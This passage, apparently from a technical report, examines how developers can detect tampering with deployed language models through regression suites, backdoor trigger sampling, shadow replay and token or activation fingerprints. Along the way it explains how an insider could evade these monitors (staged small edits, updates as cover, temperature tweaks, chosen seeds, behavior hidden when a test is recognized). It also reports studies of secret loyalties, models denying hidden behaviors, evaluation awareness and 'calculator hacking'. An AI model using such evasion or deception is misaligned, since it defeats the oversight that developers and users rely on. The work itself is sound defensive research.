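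Any setting that isn't held fixed during this exercise inflates the measured variation. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) describes an early run in which a command-line tool picked up settings from the machine it ran on. Two answers to the same question, both produced without tampering, then scored 0.95 apart on a measure of difference in meaning. After fixing the problem, the study adopted a threshold of 0.608.

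Suppose the developer wants a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ on every acceptable configuration $c$. The threshold then has to satisfy

$$\tau \ge \max_c \, Q_{1-\alpha}(c),$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}(c)$ is the score that honest runs on $c$ exceed with probability $\alpha$. Adding a configuration to the list can raise this maximum but never lower it. One noisy setup makes the test less sensitive everywhere, and an insider who could get such a setup approved would gain room to make changes on all the others.

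Karvonen and colleagues measured how much this can matter. Their score for a token is zero if the reference model would have picked the same token, and rises the more strongly the reference model preferred another. The table gives the 99.9th percentile, which one score in a thousand exceeds. The reference model ran on a single Nvidia H200 GPU.

| What produced the tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | Llama 3.1 8B |
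|---|---|---|
| Approved setup, one H200 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Approved setup, four H200s | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Approved setup, one A100 (an older GPU) | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Same weights, different engine | 5.24 | 0.12 |
| Altered: 8-bit storage of the model's working memory | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| Altered: weights cut to 4 bits | 3.07 | 2.69 |

For Llama, the honest setups barely differ from one another and both alterations are easy to distinguish from them, so accepting all four honest setups barely weakens detection. For the Qwen model, an honest run on the older GPU, the A100, scores higher than a run with 4-bit weights, so a rule that judged single tokens and accepted the A100 would also accept the 4-bit weights.

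Averaging over many tokens recovers some of the lost sensitivity. With both GPU types in the accepted pool, Karvonen and colleagues still detected the 4-bit Qwen weights reliably within a few thousand tokens. With the same averaged score, they could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, even from 10,000 tokens, though a few thousand were enough when the service and the reference used the same hardware and engine. Another statistic detected the temperature change in the mixed pool, which is a good reason to run several scores.

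The main pool excludes the different engine because its deviations were as large as those from a deliberate alteration. Its users had the right weights but got different behavior. Whether to count that difference as noise is a policy decision, and the developer should make it before seeing an alarm, when it isn't yet looking for a way to explain one away.

More test prompts can't repair a threshold that is too loose. Write a measured difference as

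$$D = \Delta + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the effect of tampering, $b$ is the shift caused by an acceptable difference in configuration, and $\varepsilon$ is sampling error. Quadrupling the number of independent prompts halves the typical size of $\varepsilon$ but leaves $b$ where it was. Alimoğlu found something similar in a small synthetic experiment. The threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repetitions and rejected 104 of 105 answers taken from different questions. But when the attacker fabricated an answer to the same question, the check passed it in 27 of 29 trials, even though it compared each answer with five fresh runs. More runs gave a better estimate of a distance that was already inside the limit.

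The better remedy is for the developer to keep a reference for each GPU type and engine, and compare each deployment with the one that matches. Then $b$ shrinks and each threshold can be tight. This takes more hardware and bookkeeping, and someone has to protect all the references.

### The price of a false alarm

Suppose a developer tests one endpoint (an address where a service accepts requests) every hour, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. That sounds strict. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the expected number of false alarms is

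$$24 \times 365 \times 0.001 = 8.76,$$

or about nine per endpoint per year. A company with 50 endpoints would get about 438, more than one a day. If someone really tampered with a given endpoint once in ten years, and the test caught it, that alarm would arrive among roughly 88 false ones from the same endpoint.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes brief tampering harder to catch. Suppose that honest hourly scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each hour is independent. A threshold of 3.09 gives the nine false alarms a year, and 3.72 cuts them to about one. If tampering raises the average score by 3, the lower threshold catches it after about two hours on average and the higher one after about four. The extra delay hardly matters if the change is permanent. But if the insider reverses the change after an hour, the lower threshold has a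 46 percent chance of catching it and the higher one has a 24 percent chance.

Smaller changes suffer more. If tampering raises the average score by only 1, the expected wait goes from 55 hours to nearly 13 days.

A running total handles small, lasting changes better. Factories have long used one called CUSUM to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. With $S_t$ as the score in hour $t$, the test computes

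$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds 5. Under the same assumptions it also gives about nine false alarms a year, but it catches the small change after about 10 hours instead of 55. It gains nothing against a change that lasts one hour, so a developer would want both tests.

Real scores are not independent from hour to hour, because heavy traffic or a new GPU driver can shift them for a whole afternoon. False alarms then come in clusters. A developer might plan for the rates above, but should check them against several weeks of operation without tampering before relying on them.

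### Routine updates as cover

So far we have assumed that the approved version stays the same. In practice, developers often change prompts, engines and weights, and each change gives an insider opportunities to tamper that numerical noise does not.

The simplest way to hide an unauthorized change is to put it inside a large approved update. People expect the new version to behave differently, so a big difference is unlikely to raise suspicion. SolarWinds' customers received a backdoor this way, in an ordinary software update. Developers can defend against this by releasing each change separately. If a release changes only the inference engine, the developer can measure the expected difference in advance, and a new political slant will be hard to attribute to the engine. Releasing the engine, the system prompt and the weights a day apart takes longer than releasing them together, and engineers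 will resent the delay. Splitting up the weights themselves doesn't help, because a training run produces one new set of weights with thousands of intended and unintended changes mixed together.

An insider can also divide an alteration into steps that are each too small to raise an alarm. KL divergence is a common measure of the distance between two models' next-token probabilities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

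KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change's size. Suppose the alarm threshold for a minor prompt edit is 0.002 nats per token, and an insider makes ten edits of 0.001 nats each. Every edit passes if the developer compares it only with the previous version. If all ten push the model in the same direction, the total change is ten times as large as one edit, so the divergence from the original is about 100 times as large, or 0.1 nats. Ten honest edits in unrelated directions would add up to only about 0.01 nats.

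A cumulative comparison uses this gap. The developer compares each new version with both the previous version and a fixed version from months ago, and sets a separate limit for the difference from the fixed version. In this example, a limit of 0.03 nats would pass the unrelated edits and catch the coordinated ones.

Creating a new reference after an update can make an earlier alteration permanent. For example, an insider might edit the system prompt in March without the hourly tests detecting it. If the developer upgrades the engine in April, sees the expected differences, and saves the running system as its new reference, the reference will also contain the March edit. To prevent this, the developer should build each new reference from the reviewed files, never from the running system. It should also keep the old references signed and usable, which requires keeping the matching engine and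 access to the right type of GPU.

Old references become less useful as legitimate changes accumulate, because after a year almost every answer will differ from the old one. They work best for behavior that updates should not change, such as whether the model treats two political parties alike. They can also help find when a suspicious behavior first appeared. If the behavior persists once it appears, a developer with 64 saved versions can find the first affected one in about six tests by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range.

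If every engine upgrade sets off an alarm and investigators always trace it to the upgrade, staff learn to close the next alarm without looking. An insider who knows the release calendar can then wait for an upgrade day to make an unauthorized change. The team can avoid some of these alarms by writing down before each release which scores should move and by how much, then investigating only departures from that forecast. A second automatic test with fresh prompts can filter out chance alarms before anyone sees them, although it may also dismiss a change that lasted only minutes. Separate releases and matched references reduce the remaining alarms to a number that staff can investigate properly. Someone outside the release team should sign off on each dismissal, because the engineer who dismisses an alarm may have caused it.

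## What do regression tests catch, and what do they miss?

Many of the scores that set off these alarms come from a regression suite, a fixed set of test prompts that a developer runs on every version of a model. Software teams have long used such suites to check that fixing one thing hasn't broken another. To look for tampering, the developer sends each prompt to both the reference model and the deployed system, grades the two answers, and checks whether the grades differ by more than the noise floor.

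### Building a suite

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test suite for finding changes in a model's dispositions. One set of 30 questions tests whether the model turns down money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Another set of 30 tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A second model writes six phrasings of each question, which gives 180 prompts per set. A third set contains 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Each model version answers every prompt twice, because a single answer may be a fluke.

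A model that misreads one phrasing of a question will probably misread the other five, so the six phrasings aren't independent evidence. Kaplan therefore uses the 30 questions as the units of statistical analysis. Counting all 180 prompts as independent could understate the margin of error by a factor of up to $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4.

A program can grade a math answer, but open-ended answers usually need another language model as the grader. When Kaplan's grader rescored the same 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time. The grader accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models' answers. More questions would improve the suite more than a better grader would. Kaplan also argues that a grader's consistent mistakes largely cancel because it makes them on both versions. They don't cancel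 if the tampering changes only things the grader can't recognize.

On the first set of questions, the noise floor was typically about 3 percentage points. Kaplan uses this kind of noise to calculate the smallest change the suite would detect 80 percent of the time. This was about 3 points for a model that almost always gave the desired answer, 6.5 to 11 points for models with more varied answers, and 11 to 23 points for the 35 harmful requests. So if this suite shows no change in refusals, the model could still be complying with ten more harmful requests in every hundred. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions.

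An insider who has read the test suite can adjust an unauthorized change until the model passes. The developer should therefore hide some of the prompts from the people who train and serve the model, and replace them regularly. Replacing prompts is easy if the developer keeps a reference model, because the developer can compare both models' answers to a new prompt without needing old scores. Test requests should also come from ordinary-looking accounts and take the same route as users' requests. Otherwise, someone who controls routing could send requests from a known test account to an unaltered copy of the model.

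The suite also has to cover the settings that users get. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on correct advice. On the first set of questions, the altered model scored 1.2 points lower than the copy with reasoning on, which was within the noise, and 30.4 points lower with reasoning off. It gave harmful answers to 2 percent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 percent with it off. A developer who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have passed this model, and anyone who later turned reasoning off to save money would have exposed users to the change.

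### Is the difference real?

In a hypothetical suite of 1,000 prompts whose answers are graded right or wrong, the reference model passes 900 and the deployed system passes 890. The table shows how the two sets of results overlap.

| | Deployed system passes | Deployed system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model passes | 885 | 15 |
| Reference model fails | 5 | 95 |

The two systems got the same result on 980 prompts, which tell us nothing about which one is better. The evidence is in the other 20, where the result flipped. If the deployed system is no worse than the reference, each flip is like a coin toss, as likely to go one way as the other. The probability that 15 or more of the 20 flips count against the deployed system is

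$$p = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.021.$$

If someone compared only the totals, 900 and 890, as if they came from separate sets of prompts, they would get a $p$ of about 0.23 and probably dismiss the difference. This is why Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question. The coin-toss calculation is a form of McNemar's test (1947). Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted it to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has damaged it, so they test only for a decline. Tampering can push a score either way, so an investigator should double $p$, here to 0.041.

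Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 prompts. A plain rerun flipped 1.3 percent of the scores, and harmless changes of engine or hardware flipped up to 2.8 percent. The test flagged none of these. It flagged 8-bit storage of the model's working memory, which lowered accuracy by only 0.79 points. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and the test flagged it using about 20,000 prompts.

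That last result involved some luck. If $f$ is the share of scores that flip, $\delta$ the true drop in accuracy and $N$ the number of prompts, the statistical power of the test (its chance of reporting a real drop) is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{N/f} - 1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve and 1.645 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. With $\delta = 0.003$, $N = 20{,}000$ and $f = 0.042$, the power is about two in three. A third of such drops would escape, and more would with the stricter thresholds that hourly monitoring needs.

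The test can also miss a large change if flips in opposite directions cancel out. One compressed version of the 8B model flipped 8.7 percent of the scores with almost no effect on accuracy. Kübler and colleagues think flagging it might be a false positive, because the model hadn't become worse. In an integrity check, it would be a true positive, because the weights had changed and the flip rate was three times that of any harmless rerun. A developer that has measured its noise floor should test the number of flips as well as their direction.

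An overall score can hide a change in one area. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven dispositions. Two clearly shifted, but the combined score didn't move. To catch such changes, Kübler and colleagues add a test for the task with the worst drop. For one version with 8-bit weights, the pooled test gave a $p$-value of 0.21 and the worst-task test gave 0.014.

Testing many areas separately produces more false alarms. Forty tests at the 5 percent level produce two false alarms on average when the model hasn't changed, and Kaplan found two on the first question set in 40 comparisons of a model with itself. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalyzed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A developer that tests forty areas needs a similar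 correction.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping prompts whose results almost never flip. On one large benchmark, this removed nearly half the prompts and kept more than 85 percent of the flips that two compressed models caused. This works well for saving money when testing for general damage, but it is riskier when testing for tampering, because a single changed answer is most suspicious on a question that the approved version always answers the same way.

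### The dispute over ChatGPT

In the best-known comparison of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In the first version of the study, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent in three months, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

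*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published soon afterward in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, points out that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. It reports that on 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". It argues that neither version was really checking for divisors, so the model had changed its default guess rather than lost an ability. It distinguishes a model's capabilities, which come mostly from pretraining and should be fairly stable, from its behavior, which fine-tuning can change drastically.

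Chen and colleagues revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version no longer worked through the problem when asked to. The critics had used harder composites, excluding numbers with factors below 30, while the revised study included easy ones such as 16,450. This difference may explain why the March version's good score on the mixed set seems to contradict the critics' findings.

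Their coding test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent, apparently because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With that extra text removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52 to 70 percent, so whether GPT-4 appeared to get better or worse at programming depended on the grader.

Nobody in this dispute denied that the behavior had changed. The study measured some of the noise by repeating an opinion survey on each version of GPT-3.5. Answers differed between runs on 2.8 percent of questions for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version, but on 27 percent between the two versions. The test suite gave strong evidence of a change, but its results were at first misleading about what had changed. Authorization was barely in question because OpenAI itself offered both versions to customers,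 labeled by date.

### Rare triggers

If a share $q$ of users' prompts meets a backdoor's trigger, then a random sample of $n$ prompts includes at least one of them with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If one prompt in a million meets a trigger, a test set of 10,000 representative prompts has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one that does. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes roughly $3/q$ prompts, where $q$ is the fraction of prompts that meet the trigger and is small.

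| Prompts that meet the trigger | Prompts needed for a 95 percent chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A test set can include the trigger and still miss the backdoor. If the model responds to its trigger only 70 percent of the time, the last figure rises to about 4.3 million. The grader must also flag one bad answer among millions. If its labels were as inconsistent as those of Kaplan's grader, 3 million answers would produce about 45,000 inconsistent labels. Rerunning each flagged prompt several times on both systems would rule out most of these, since a real backdoor should appear repeatedly in the deployed system.

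An attacker can combine ordinary clues to make a backdoor that activates on about one prompt in a million. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two clues at once, such as signs of American software and a company name that wouldn't appear in the developer's own tests. If each clue appears in one prompt in a thousand, independently of the other, both appear together in one in a million.

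Targeted prompts can greatly improve the odds. A tester who suspects a backdoor in government software can write prompts only about that. If one in a thousand of these prompts meets the trigger condition, 3,000 prompts give a 95 percent chance that at least one does. But if the guess is wrong and the trigger is a politician's name, $q$ is zero for these prompts and adding more won't help.

Some backdoor triggers are easier to guess than others. A password of ten random lowercase letters has about 141 trillion possibilities, so guessing it is hopeless. But ordinary users won't type it by accident, so the attacker needs a way to get it into the model's input. A backdoor meant to affect strangers has to respond to something they write, such as the name of a country, company or public figure, and testers can at least make lists of those.

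The number of tests grows quickly, however. Lamerton and Roger consider testing every plausible beneficiary of a secret loyalty under every plausible condition, with perhaps 20 conversations for each pair. Testing 200 politicians under 50 conditions would take 200,000 conversations, each several turns long and in need of grading. They conclude that auditors would have to choose the most likely candidates first.

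### Auditing for hidden behaviors

Lamerton and Roger also measured how much an auditor has to know to detect a model's loyalty to one politician. Their three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, were supposed to show this loyalty when a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help that politician. In new conversations of this kind, each of the three encouraged the user about 70 percent of the time. They did so in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations without the extreme intent, and in at most 1 percent of those about other politicians. On ordinary chat, their next-token probabilities differed from those of the original models by less than 0.006 nats per token, which a grader reading the answers would probably never notice.

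The auditors used five black-box techniques, which need only the model's text and not its weights. These included asking the model directly about its loyalties and writing the start of its answer for it to continue. The auditors detected nothing when they didn't have the politician's name, even if they knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. With the name, their best combination of technique and model succeeded in 17 percent of attempts, and several combinations still found nothing.

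Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model and grades them, did no better without the name. When the researchers gave it both the name and the condition, human readers found the behavior in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the three models. They also found loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations with the smallest original model, which nobody had made loyal. Someone who tested only the suspect model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Running the same conversations on the reference model guards against this mistake if the loyalty was introduced after approval.

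The experiments were small, with 30 completions for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge (ten prompts sampled three times each). Even if all 30 were independent, zero detections would be compatible with a true detection rate of nearly 10 percent. The study covers one scenario and no model larger than 32 billion weights, so it is weak evidence of how well a frontier model would hide a loyalty. The models also showed the loyalty less reliably in conversations unlike those in their training data. Lamerton and Roger expect a well-funded attacker could fix this.

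Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rated how concerning they were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned. This fell to 3 of 5 when a sixteenth of the data was poisoned, and 1 of 3 when a thirty-second was. These counts are small, but one clearly poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. The method needs access to the training data, so it can't detect a model that someone trained elsewhere and swapped in. The poisoned conversations also openly encouraged extreme acts, and the method might miss subtler ones.

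Automated auditors did better in a larger experiment. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors and trained to deny it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated them, with up to ten guesses per investigation. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of investigations with ordinary chat alone, and in 30.9 percent when it also had summaries of Petri's conversations. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Most of the improvement came from models that were already easier to audit, and it largely disappeared on the hardest group.

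I would not read 58 percent as a ceiling.

The investigator was a small model by 2026 standards, and it had no reference model to compare with. Allowing it ten guesses was generous, though, because in a real investigation someone would have to check each one.

### Models that recognize tests

The rare-trigger calculation assumes that test prompts resemble real ones, but models are increasingly able to tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the closed models, the newest in each company's family did best.

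These models were answering a direct question, so the scores don't show that they notice tests unprompted or behave differently when they do. There is some evidence that they notice. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation, and that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly guessed which benchmark it was taking. Kaplan cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

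An insider could evade regression tests by planting a behavior that switches off whenever a conversation looks like a test. The behavior might then affect most users without ever appearing in the suite. But if the model misclassified one test prompt in ten as real, a suite of 1,000 prompts would give the behavior 100 chances to appear. The insider could reduce that risk by limiting the behavior to conversations that were very likely to be real, but then it would affect fewer users.

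Kaplan found that the most test-like prompts in the suite showed no less drift than the others, although the study can't rule out an effect. Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by writing prompts in the untidy style of real users or by using recorded real requests.

### Broad changes

Regression tests are most dependable when a change affects many ordinary answers and the tests include questions about it. Between March and June 2023, the share of survey questions on which GPT-4 would give an opinion fell from 97.6 to 22.1 percent. Asking both versions the same 20 questions would have been enough to show this. About 15 of the responses would have changed, all or nearly all from giving an opinion to not giving one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 15 would go that way only once in 32,768 tries.

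Detecting political bias takes more questions but is still easy. If 4 percent of graded answers flip through noise alone, evenly in both directions, and tampering shifts another 10 percent toward one party, about 220 independent political questions give an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. A similar calculation applies to a general rise in compliance with harmful requests, or to sabotage that lowers a benchmark score by several points. Banerjee and Aarne's optimism about catching sabotage and bias is therefore justified for effects of several points, but not for effects smaller than one point.

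Regression tests can miss even a broad change if no question measures it. OpenAI's release tests didn't specifically track flattery, which is partly why the company released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The trait is not hard to find, since Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator reliably identified it through ordinary chat.

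## What does replaying real traffic through the approved model show?

In shadow replay, the developer takes user requests recorded on its servers, runs them through the reference model, and compares its answers with those the deployed system gave. Real requests cover subjects that no test writer thought of, and if one of them contained a backdoor's trigger, the log may already hold the bad answer. The check also works on behavior that switches off during tests, because the deployed system answered a real user before anyone picked the request for replay.

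### From a recorded request to a human reviewer

Suppose a user has been discussing home loans with a chatbot and asks, in the third message, which of two banks is better. To check the answer, the developer would:

1. Pick requests at random after the answers have gone out, so that nobody on the serving side knows in advance which ones to leave alone.
2. Protect users' privacy, either by removing names and account details or by keeping the text in a closed environment that releases only scores.
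3. Restore everything the model had to work with, including the system prompt, earlier messages, tool results and settings.
4. Run the reference model, preferably on the same type of chip and the same engine as the deployed system.
5. Compare the results and allow for the noise floor.
6. Send the largest differences to people who can read both answers.

Removing names can destroy evidence of tampering. If software replaces a bank's name with a placeholder, the reference model gets a different question from the one the deployed system answered, and a trigger that depended on the name is gone. Scoring the original text in a closed environment is better for a tampering check, though it requires strict control over access.

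The replay should use the system prompt from the signed approved version. If an insider had added a line favoring one bank and the developer copied the logged prompt, the reference model would follow the same line and its answers would match the deployed model's.

Replay also works on only one answer at a time. If the reference model recommended the other bank in the third turn, the user's recorded message in the fourth might no longer make sense. The developer therefore replays each turn separately and keeps the earlier turns as recorded. This can hide the effects of tampering on later turns. Once the deployed system has recommended a bank and the user has asked how to apply, both systems will explain how, so their answers can match on the fourth turn even if tampering caused the recommendation in the third.

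The developer can compare the models in two ways. The first is to have the reference model generate its own answer and a grader judge whether it differs in meaning from the deployed model's answer. If the grader finds different recommendations in 3 percent of pairs where both answers come from the reference model (the noise floor), and in 8 percent of pairs with one answer from each model, the developer needs to explain the extra 5 points. The second way is to run the answer the user received through the reference model and compute the probability it assigns to each token. This produces no second answer to read, but it detects much smaller changes.

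### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a replay experiment by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut conversations off after a user's message and had the next, still unreleased model write the reply. A separate grader model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as disallowed sexual content and lying about tools. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the new model's rate of misbehavior. After its release, the same grader measured the actual rate in real traffic.

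The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and locked revised forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, they found 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92 percent) and the usual test in 7 (54 percent). The sample is small, and the two methods differ by only five cases. Three of those five concerned extremism, where the usual test couldn't predict a direction because it had recorded essentially no failures for any model.

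The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model's rates did about as well overall. The biggest miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

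OpenAI also says the experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 replies, a behavior at that rate would appear once on average, and 37 percent of such samples would contain no examples. A new kind of misbehavior had to be more common to be found, about 1 in 35,000, because the team assumed its automated audit needed at least ten examples among some 700,000 replies.

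OpenAI built the method to forecast how a candidate model would behave. That it could also detect tampering is an inference from how it works. If the forecast rate of some misbehavior for the approved model were 10 per 100,000 and the rate in deployment were 60, the developer would have a reason to investigate. But the gap could have another cause. In the calculator-hacking case, the observed rate was 21 times the forecast, and this appears to be mainly because the simulation was unrealistic.

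To trace their errors, Williams and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a tampering check, replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates apart from chance variation, but large gaps remained for some behaviors. The team suspected that its test software generated replies differently from the production software, a problem it says it has since fixed. Without those gaps, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer who wanted to use these rates as an alarm would have to repeat the same-model replay until the gaps were small, then treat the remaining gaps as the noise floor.

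A replay should also compare the same requests from the same week. Williams and colleagues found that many behaviors varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and its successor. System prompt updates may have caused some of this variation, and a tampering check would have to account for them separately.

### Replaying tools, and replaying public conversations

Replay is harder when a model uses tools, because the files and websites it used may have changed. Letting the replayed model act on live systems could also cause damage. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate tool results, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. A judge tried to tell the real continuation from the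 simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without these aids and 49.5 percent with them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September.

Scoring the served tokens avoids most of this work because the log already contains the tool results that the deployed system received. The reference model only has to score what the system wrote next.

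People outside the company have no such log. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried replacing it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models and predicted real misbehavior rates to within a factor of about three on average. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in the replay, at a rate similar to the real one. The errors were about 37 times larger for behaviors tied to tools and long tasks than for other behaviors, probably because WildChat contains mostly short chats.

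For a tampering check, a developer could send the same WildChat conversations to the deployed system and the reference model. The age of the data would matter less, because the developer wouldn't need to predict how often users make each request, and they would also avoid handling private conversations. But the WildChat conversations would be test prompts, with the coverage gaps that shadow replay is meant to avoid.

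### Scoring the served tokens

The reference model scores an answer by reading the request and the served text together in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues note that a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text. The reference model also scores each token based on the served tokens before it, so one early difference doesn't make the rest of the comparison meaningless.

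The simplest score is the token's surprise, $-\log p_{\text{ref}}(t)$, which is near zero for a token the reference model considered almost certain. Its average over many tokens estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_{\text{ref}}(t)] = H(p_{\text{dep}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{dep}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the entropy $H(p_{\text{dep}})$ measures how much randomness there is in the deployed system's choices. Tampering adds the KL divergence and usually pushes the average up. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, cutting Llama 3.1 8B to 4-bit weights raised it from 0.50 to 0.56 nats.

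Someone who knows about the test can cancel this increase by lowering the temperature, which makes the system sample likely tokens more often. This reduces $H(p_{\text{dep}})$ and offsets the added divergence. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the 4-bit model's temperature until its average matched the original's, and the surprise test then performed little better than guessing.

Their method, Token-DiFR, is much harder to fool because the service and the reference model share a random seed. As in ordinary sampling, the reference model's choice $\hat t$ is the token with the highest total of raw score $\ell_i$ and seeded noise $T g_i$. If the service returned token $t^*$, the score is

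$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

In the home-loan conversation, suppose the next word is the recommendation and the temperature is 1.

| Possible next word | Raw score | Shared noise | Total | Score if served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| second | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| neither | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 3.2 |

Before the noise is added, "first" is the most probable word, at 58 percent, so a test that flags improbable words would not flag it if the service returned it. With the shared noise, the approved model should have written "second", so "first" gets a score of 0.4. In the experiments, fewer than one in a thousand tokens generated by the approved model on matching hardware scored that high. The method caps very large scores so that one outlier can't dominate the average.

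The shared seed would be especially useful for detecting a mild bias. Suppose the approved model recommends each of two banks half the time, and an altered model recommends the first bank 70 percent of the time. Each recommendation looks normal by itself. But with a shared seed, the altered model would give a different recommendation from the approved model in one conversation in five, and most of these differences would be too large for rounding error to explain.

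Honest setups usually matched on over 98 percent of tokens, but the match fell to 97 percent for the mixture-of-experts model on an older chip, and to 95 percent with a different engine. With 4-bit weights, 92 or 93 percent of tokens still matched. Only a small minority of tokens therefore provide evidence, so the test averages over many tokens. With 300 tokens, a batch from the 4-bit model scored higher than an honest batch more than 99.9 percent of the time. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, detection was somewhat worse at 300 tokens but essentially perfect at 1,000.

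The service has to record its seeds for this to work. They should come from something the serving machine doesn't control, such as a secret function of the request number. Otherwise, an insider could write a short answer, try many seeds, and log the one that makes the answer look most normal.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A matching token carries little information about what happened inside the model. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares activations, the long list of numbers a model computes to produce each token. The service compresses this list to a few numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, then stores the result. The reference model later does the same for the same text, and the distance between the two short lists is the score. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights from two tokens this way, without a shared seed.

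*From Models to Services* (2026) describes TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprint method, as able to detect changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. But Karvonen and colleagues report that its single fixed threshold failed to detect small deviations such as quantization. A classifier they trained on TOPLOC's measurements did detect 4-bit weights, but it needed more stored data than Activation-DiFR for the same accuracy.

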